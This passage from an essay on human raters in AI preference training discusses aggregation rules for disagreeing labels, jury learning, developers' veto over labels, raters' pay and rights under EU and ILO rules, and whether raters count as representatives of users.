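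The methods also left different amounts of data. The unanimous set was small because raters disagreed on about 85% of the responses. The amount of data probably doesn't explain the whole pattern, because averaging also leaves only one rating per response and did nearly as well as keeping every rating. Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement contains a useful signal. Their results don't show which method represents raters best, because GPT-4o mini scored how toxic the models' answers were, not how closely they matched what raters wanted.

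Siththaranjan and colleagues show how much a developer can change a reward model's preferences without changing any labels. They trained reward models on Anthropic's comparisons and tested them on jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a model into giving a harmful answer. A reward model trained only on helpfulness labels preferred the harmful response 52% of the time, compared with less than 4% for one trained only on harmlessness labels and 25% for one trained on both. The researchers then trained a reward model on the same combined labels to predict a range of scores for each response, and judged responses by the low end of that range. This model preferred the harmful response 13% of the time and was almost as good at judging helpfulness as the standard model trained on both sets.

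### Choosing the rule in the open

Conitzer and colleagues want developers to treat aggregation as a separate, visible step. In one of their proposals, several raters rank the same responses, and the developer combines the rankings with a stated voting rule before training a reward model. In another, a model learns to predict how people with different characteristics would rate a response. The developer then combines predictions for a simulated sample of everyone the system affects.

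Stating the aggregation rule doesn't make it the right one, since respectable rules can produce different winners from the same votes. Conitzer and colleagues give an example with 23 voters and three options. C wins under Borda count, with 25 points to B's 24 and A's 20. If C is eliminated for having the fewest first-place votes and its supporters' votes transfer, A beats B by 12 to 11. B wins under ranked pairs.

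The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that no rule for combining rankings of three or more options can meet a short list of reasonable conditions unless one voter dictates the result. One condition is that the group's choice between A and B should not depend on what people think of C. Borda count violates this condition, as the political example shows. A developer that takes social choice theory seriously will know which conditions each rule violates, but it still has to choose a rule.

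The aggregation rule also affects how easily one rater can shift the result. Suppose two raters give a response 6 out of 10 and the third thinks it deserves 3. By reporting 0, the third rater can lower the average from 5 to 4, closer to their own view. The median stays at 6 whichever score they report. A developer worried about such tactics could use medians, but they would ignore how strongly the dissenter objects.

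*Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) presents a method that lets whoever runs a system choose whose labels count. The method learns to predict how each rater in a dataset would label a new comment. A moderator specifies a jury, for example six men and six women divided equally among four ethnic groups. The system fills the seats with matching raters, predicts each one's label and combines the predictions. It repeats this with different raters to measure how stable the result is.

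Gordon and colleagues asked 18 moderators of online communities to design juries for judging toxic comments. The juries had 2.9 times the original dataset's share of people who weren't white and 31.5 times its share of non-binary people. Using these juries changed 14% of the classifications. The raters hadn't changed any of their labels, so the differences came from the moderators' choice of jurors.

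Jury learning makes the developer's control explicit without giving raters any power of their own. The word "jury" overstates their role, because real jurors hear the case and these raters may never learn that a system has predicted their votes. The method can also find the smallest change in the jury's make-up that would reverse a decision. That helps a careful moderator see how fragile a verdict is, but a less careful one could use it to pick a jury that gives the desired answer.

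### Whether a veto amounts to authorship

A developer can also point to its veto, since it decides whether a model is released. One reply is that selecting among other people's judgments isn't the same as making them, just as a magazine editor who chooses one of 200 photographs controls the cover but didn't take the picture.

This reply is weak for labels that the developer reads. If a comparison doesn't allow ties, a developer that overturns one answer has chosen the other, and a developer that considers a label and keeps it has endorsed it. If its staff had reviewed all 50,000 labels this way, the dataset would contain the developer's judgment regardless of who first labeled the comparisons.

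The reply is much stronger for the 49,500 labels that nobody checked. A publisher that reads 500 entries of a 50,000-entry dictionary can fire the lexicographers or pulp the whole edition, and it is responsible for what it prints. But that power and responsibility do not show that it had a view on the definitions it never read.

A veto also can't supply a judgment that no rater made. Suppose the best reply to the father of the feverish baby would tell him to see a doctor tonight and also ask whether the baby is feeding. If no rater values the question, no filter or voting rule will find a preference for it in the labels. The developer would have to notice the omission and add the preference by writing examples or changing the guidelines.

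The developer's veto over labels counts heavily against the idea that raters govern the model. The developer can drop, outvote or reweight raters' labels without telling them, and raters can't insist on any answer. But the labels it never examined are still not its own judgments. To know how far a model's training data reflects the developer's judgment, one would need to know how many labels its staff reviewed and how they chose which ones to review.

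## What developers would owe raters who count as constituents

Rating is paid work, often tiring and sometimes upsetting, so a developer has some duties to its raters no matter whose judgment the model reflects. A rater who copies the developer's answers perfectly has as strong a claim to be paid on time as one who decides hard cases alone. Other proposals, such as giving raters a vote on the guidelines, make sense only if raters are constituents as well as workers, so they need a separate justification.

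### Duties to raters as workers

Fair pay should cover the hours raters spend on guidelines and practice tasks, and the comparisons the developer later throws away. Safety matters most for people who try to provoke a model into bad behaviour, as some of Anthropic's raters did, because they have to read whatever it writes. They need to be warned beforehand and be free to skip an item without losing money. Honest terms would include how the developer checks the work and what can get a rater dropped. Refusing to pay for an unexpected label is especially hard to defend when the guidelines left the answer open, because the rater then loses money over something the developer failed to specify.

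Partnership on AI, a non-profit whose members include AI companies, has published guidance for buyers of "data enrichment", its term for labelling and similar work. It recommends pay above the local living wage, a pilot before the main project, clear instructions and a regular way for workers to raise problems. Fairwork, a research project based in Oxford, scores labour platforms on pay, conditions, contracts, management and representation. Data workers in Kenya have formed the Data Labelers Association to press for better treatment.

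Fairwork uses "representation" to mean that workers can organise and bargain with management. A union can negotiate raters' hours without taking a position on whether a model should discuss an election. So a developer could recognise a union and still treat its raters purely as instruments, or it could give a public panel real power over the model and pay the panel's members badly.

### The EU's Platform Work Directive

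The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2831* (2024), known as the Platform Work Directive, covers work done entirely online if a platform organises the work at a customer's request, for pay, and uses automated systems to monitor workers or make decisions about them. A website that hands out rating tasks and scores raters automatically would probably qualify. A developer that buys ratings through such a site may count only as the customer, in which case most of the duties would fall on the site's operator.

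Suppose a vendor's software flags a rater in Italy for failing too many gold items. Under the directive, only a person may decide to suspend the rater's account. The vendor must give written reasons by the day the suspension takes effect and answer a request for review within two weeks. These rules protect most freelancers as well as employees. The rater could use the review to argue that the gold label was wrong, but winning would restore the account without changing how the developer trains its model.

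The directive also presumes that a person is an employee where the facts show direction and control, unless the platform can prove otherwise. National law decides which facts count. A company that sees raters as instruments may use detailed rules, gold labels and weekly audits to make them apply its judgment, but these controls may also be evidence that it is their employer. If raters are employees, the platform must consult their representatives before it substantially changes its automated monitoring or decision-making. This consultation covers how the software scores raters, but not what the model should say.

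The directive applies wherever a platform is based, but only to work performed in the EU, so it would not have covered Sparrow's British raters or most of InstructGPT's.

Governments had until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. Four of the 27 met the deadline, according to Stawiska's *Only four EU countries met the deadline* (2026). They appear to be Italy, Estonia, Slovakia and Lithuania, the countries tagged in Haász's *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre* (2026). The day before the deadline, eight governments, including Germany's and Denmark's, had not published a draft, according to Simet and Bacciarelli's *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (2026). A directive binds governments rather than private companies, so raters in the other 23 countries mostly have to wait for national laws.

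A new treaty could eventually cover more raters, though it binds only countries that ratify it. In June 2026 the International Labour Organization, a United Nations agency, adopted a convention on platform work by 406 votes to 8, as Co-op News reports in *International Labour Conference adopts first convention on decent work*. The convention covers platform workers whatever their employment status, according to Eurofound's *Adoption of ILO Convention No. 193* (2026). Digital Watch's *ILO adopts Decent Work in the Platform Economy Convention 2026* lists data work among the jobs it addresses.

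### Why influence alone doesn't earn a say

None of these rules gives raters a say in how a model behaves. Supporters of the strong constituent view think raters should have one because their judgment shapes the model.

Raters shape the model, but so do customers whose prompts a developer trains on, and influence can bring duties rather than votes. If a witness uses a word that could mean "pushed" or "hit", a court interpreter has to pick one, and the defendant may go to prison because of that choice. This is a good reason to train interpreters and expect them to be impartial, but it doesn't entitle them to vote with the jury.

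People usually earn money or credit for their contributions rather than control, which weakens the argument that raters deserve some control because they contribute knowledge the developer lacks. A nurse whose comparisons improve a model's advice about fevers may deserve a higher fee, or even royalties, without gaining a right to decide what the model says about politics.

Conscience gives raters a narrower claim, which is to be excused from work that goes against their beliefs. A rater may think it wrong to reward a model for flattering its users, for example, and a decent employer would let that rater decline the task. The rater still wouldn't be entitled to stop the developer from giving the task to someone else.

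A promise is a stronger basis for an obligation to raters. If a developer tells a panel that it will adopt the majority's answer to some question, it owes it to the members to do so, even if it comes to dislike the answer. This is close to Coyne's condition that the developer must consent to raters' authority. The members' claim therefore extends only as far as the promise did.

### Representatives and the people they represent

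The word "constituent" can mislead here. In politics, constituents are the people a representative acts for, so if raters are constituents, someone should be acting for them. But Coyne compares raters who have authority to a "mini-legislature", which would make them the representatives. Legislators have power in order to serve the public, so they owe it duties as well as having claims of their own.

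In *The Concept of Representation* (1967), the political theorist Hanna Pitkin distinguished several meanings of representation. A person may represent other people because those people authorised it or can hold the person to account afterwards. An assembly may represent a population by resembling it. In the sense Pitkin thought most important, representatives act in the interests of the people they represent and respond to their wishes.

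Ordinary raters fall short of most of these standards. Users didn't appoint them, don't know who they are and can't remove them, and the rater pools we know about don't resemble the public. Raters can still act in users' interests if developers ask them to in the guidelines and they know enough to do it. Being responsive to users is harder because raters rarely hear from them.

Political theorists also distinguish delegates, who do what their constituents want, from trustees, who do what they think is best for their constituents. Edmund Burke gave the classic defence of trustees in 1774, when he told the voters of Bristol that he owed them his judgment and would betray them if he sacrificed it to their opinion. The father with the feverish baby would probably like to hear that he can wait until morning. A rater acting as his delegate might reward a soothing answer, while one acting as his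 trustee would reward the answer that sends him to a doctor. Pitkin thought representatives need room to use their own judgment, but should rarely act against their constituents' wishes and need a good explanation when they do.

Guidelines can make raters delegates ("Choose the response that users would prefer") or trustees ("Choose the response that is best for the user"). In both roles, raters would owe users impartiality. For instance, a rater who hates long answers should not mark one down if the user needs the detail. Raters would also owe some account of their choices, which a label alone doesn't provide.

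### People affected by the model

Many democratic theorists hold that people should have a say in decisions that affect them. Suppose 40 raters help to train a model with 10 million users. Even if all 40 use the model, they make up 0.0004% of its users. The model also affects people who never use it, such as a user's baby. On this principle, raters have no better claim to decide the model's behaviour than any other 40 users.

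Giving raters more power could make matters worse. In *Nothing Comes Without Its World*, Arzberger, Buijsman and colleagues (2024) discuss the "tyranny of the crowd worker", in which models mainly serve the preferences of the few people who rate outputs or write the guidelines. A developer that let its current raters outvote its staff would replace one small group's preferences with another's.

The principle does support one special claim for raters, because guidelines set their working conditions as well as the standards for the model. Guidelines can determine how much violent text raters read and how long they have for each item, and these rules affect raters more than anyone else.

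The political theorist Robert Goodin argued in 2007 that the principle, taken literally, would give nearly everyone a say in nearly everything, because almost any decision could affect almost anyone. In *Against “Democratizing AI”*, Himmelreich (2022) opposes the call for more people to take part in more decisions about AI. He argues that this call answers no real demand for legitimacy, duplicates existing institutions and uses up resources in ways that create new injustices. He adds that popular decisions can overlook moral problems, and that wider participation may be the wrong response to the injustices that prompted the call. He would rather improve the democratic quality of the public bodies that already carry out collective decisions.

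Whether the legitimacy objection succeeds depends on the kind of power a chatbot has. Readers don't expect a vote on a newspaper's style guide, because they can buy another paper. The comparison is weaker if a few models answer most people's questions, or if a government office uses a model to decide who gets benefits. Coyne thinks that decisions made with language models are more legitimate when they rest on the judgment of a broad, representative body.

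*Democratizing AI from a Sociotechnical Perspective* replies that outside democratic control is not enough, because AI influences the democratic process itself. If voters form their opinions partly by talking to chatbots, the institutions meant to control chatbots also depend on them. Zimmermann, Zeppa and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Give Up on Democratizing AI for the Wrong Reasons*, identify eight sceptical arguments that they consider initially plausible but mistaken.

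Even if these replies succeed, they don't show that a developer's raters should have the power. Paying participants would ease one of Himmelreich's worries, since people with little spare time could then take part. But Himmelreich would leave the decisions to public institutions, and the people who want to democratise AI want the public involved, so neither side would be satisfied with a workforce that a company hired for its own purposes.

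### Six proposals and their costs

Several proposals for treating raters better combine something that any worker could claim with something that only a constituent or representative could:

| Proposal | What any rater can claim as a worker | What constituent status could add | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saying what the ratings will shape | Enough to decide whether to take the job | Enough to weigh the effects of each answer | Raters may answer differently |
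| Recording dissent | A record when a disagreement affects pay | A lasting record of minority views | Several raters per item |
| Explaining overrides | Reasons for lost pay or work | Reasons whenever the developer rejects an answer | Staff time |
| A say in the guidelines | Consultation on workload and upsetting material | A say in how the model behaves | A few people gain influence over many |
| A representative pool | Nothing beyond fair hiring | A pool that resembles the public | Recruitment, and some current raters' jobs |
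| A route of appeal | Review of suspensions and refused payments | Review of how the developer used an answer | Delay |

Telling raters what their work is for seems the easiest obligation to justify, since some people would refuse to help train a model for, say, political campaigns. But knowing the details may change their answers. In a study by Balagopalan and colleagues, raters found fewer violations when they could see the rule their judgments would enforce. A developer that wants only factual evidence might therefore explain the product in general terms without stating in each question what effect the answer will have.

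Xu, Santosh and Plank (2025), in *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck*, compare recorded dissent to a court's dissenting opinions, which remain available to later judges even though the majority's ruling binds everyone. They want developers to publish each rater's label, as Nvidia eventually did for HelpSteer2 after first releasing only average scores. They accept that this kind of pluralism costs more. Replacing one rater per comparison with three would roughly triple the wage bill. The main reason to pay for it is to let users and researchers see which answers were contested, which is a good reason but not one based on a debt to the dissenting rater.

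Explaining individual overrides could take little time. If staff check 500 labels and reject 16% of them, they have 80 decisions to explain, which takes less than seven hours at five minutes each. Filters and voting rules overrule many more labels, and nobody has a separate reason for each one, so the developer could publish the rule instead.

Raters often know better than anyone where the guidelines fail, so a sensible developer will consult them about changes. Their knowledge is a reason to listen to them as informants, but giving them a vote would need a different justification, because the changes will affect other people.

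A representative pool serves the public more than it serves raters, some of whom would lose their jobs to make room for it. Coyne argues that a developer measuring public opinion needs groups in proportion to their numbers, whereas one looking for harms needs variety, because people often notice dangers to themselves that outsiders miss. If a minority makes up 5% of the public, a random panel of 40 would include two members on average, but 13% of such panels would include none. Xu and colleagues recommend quotas, which would guarantee the minority places, though two members could still lose every vote by 38 to 2.

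A right to appeal how the developer treats a label would make sense for a panel of raters that had been promised real power. The developer never promised to follow most raters' answers, so they have a weaker claim to an appeal than users who receive harmful answers.

### A trial of asking raters about their own standpoint

In *Label from Somewhere*, Arzberger, Offerman and colleagues (2026) tried a more personal way of recording raters' judgments. They paid 30 crowd workers on Prolific £9 an hour and asked them to think about how their background affected their answers.

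Participants first named their ethnicity, gender and any disability or ability they thought relevant, and noted how each had helped or hindered them in life. They then rated the fairness of two advertisements, one for a secretarial job and one for a beauty product. Finally, they highlighted passages, tagged them with the parts of their identity that seemed relevant, and explained why.

Some people noticed things they had missed when they gave their first rating. One woman called the job advertisement "very fair", then realised that its demand for native English speakers would exclude fluent bilingual speakers. Another drew on her gender when she judged the job advertisement and on her ethnicity for the beauty product. A fixed demographic profile would not have shown which part of her background mattered to each answer.

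Participants also differed in whose experience they used. Some relied on their own, while one man said he had never faced hiring discrimination but could easily imagine how it would feel. Others admitted they might overlook problems faced by disabled people or ethnic minorities. Raters who are supposed to judge on behalf of strangers need this kind of awareness, and an ordinary label doesn't show whether they have it.

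The exercise was demanding. In follow-up interviews with five participants, one said that returning to childhood memories was emotional, and another felt guilty about the advantages of being white. Some participants wrote almost nothing. Arzberger and colleagues interpret this as a choice to hold back, although haste or confusion could also explain a one-word answer. They also warn that background details can identify someone even without a name.

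The study can't show how much the reflection changed people's judgments, because it had no comparison group. It is also not surprising that participants connected identity with fairness, since the researchers had just asked them to think about identity and had filled the texts with cues about fairness. Nobody trained a model on the answers, so we don't know whether they would improve one.

Participants took 32 minutes on average to judge two texts. At that rate, 50,000 texts would take more than 13,000 hours and cost about £120,000 in wages. The actual cost would probably be lower, since raters would need to do the introductory exercises only once. A large developer could afford it, but would have to wait longer for its data. Arzberger and colleagues suggest saving the method for high-stakes or morally complex questions.

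A developer that wants to respect its raters should also let them decline to share their life stories. The duty to protect workers from needless distress applies to every rater, while the case for collecting life stories depends on what the developer wants to learn. Guessing at raters' backgrounds would be worse than asking. The Platform Work Directive forbids platforms from using automated monitoring or decision-making systems to infer workers' ethnicity, religion or political opinions from personal data.

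### Who answers for the model

Giving raters a larger role can also make it less clear who is responsible when a model causes harm. Coyne argues that the developer keeps all the responsibility if raters only extend its judgment. If raters provide evidence or have authority, the developer has some reason not to interfere with their answers, and Coyne thinks this disperses responsibility to some degree. It may therefore be better to keep responsibility with the developer, so that someone remains answerable.

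The philosophers Alan Rubel, Clinton Castro and Adam Pham use the term "agency laundering" for handing a decision to a technology or process in a way that obscures one's responsibility. Coyne sees a similar danger in misattribution, as when a developer removes panellists who disagree with it and then presents the result as the panel's. The developer can then blame the panel if the model causes harm.

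Calling raters constituents makes this excuse more convincing, because people expect voters to share responsibility for what they voted for. *What's Democratic About 'Democratizing AI'?*, by Acosta-Navas, Kugelberg and colleagues, complains more broadly that technology companies use the language of democracy without working out how to ensure collective governance.

Coyne is right that authority can make more people responsible, but even a real transfer of power need not reduce the developer's responsibility. A hospital that needs an independent committee's approval for a drug trial is still responsible for how it runs the trial, and the committee is responsible if it approves the trial carelessly. Similarly, a panel can be to blame for a reckless vote while the company remains responsible for choosing the question, training the model and releasing it.

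The instrument view also gives developers an excuse, because they can blame a bad answer on raters for ignoring guidelines that never covered the case. To judge either excuse, outsiders need to know who the raters were, what instructions they had and who could overrule them. Kirk and colleagues ask developers to say whether they treat disagreement between raters as information or as noise, which would be a start. But Xu and colleagues cite an analysis that found the makers of major models almost stopped reporting raters' backgrounds and training after 2022.
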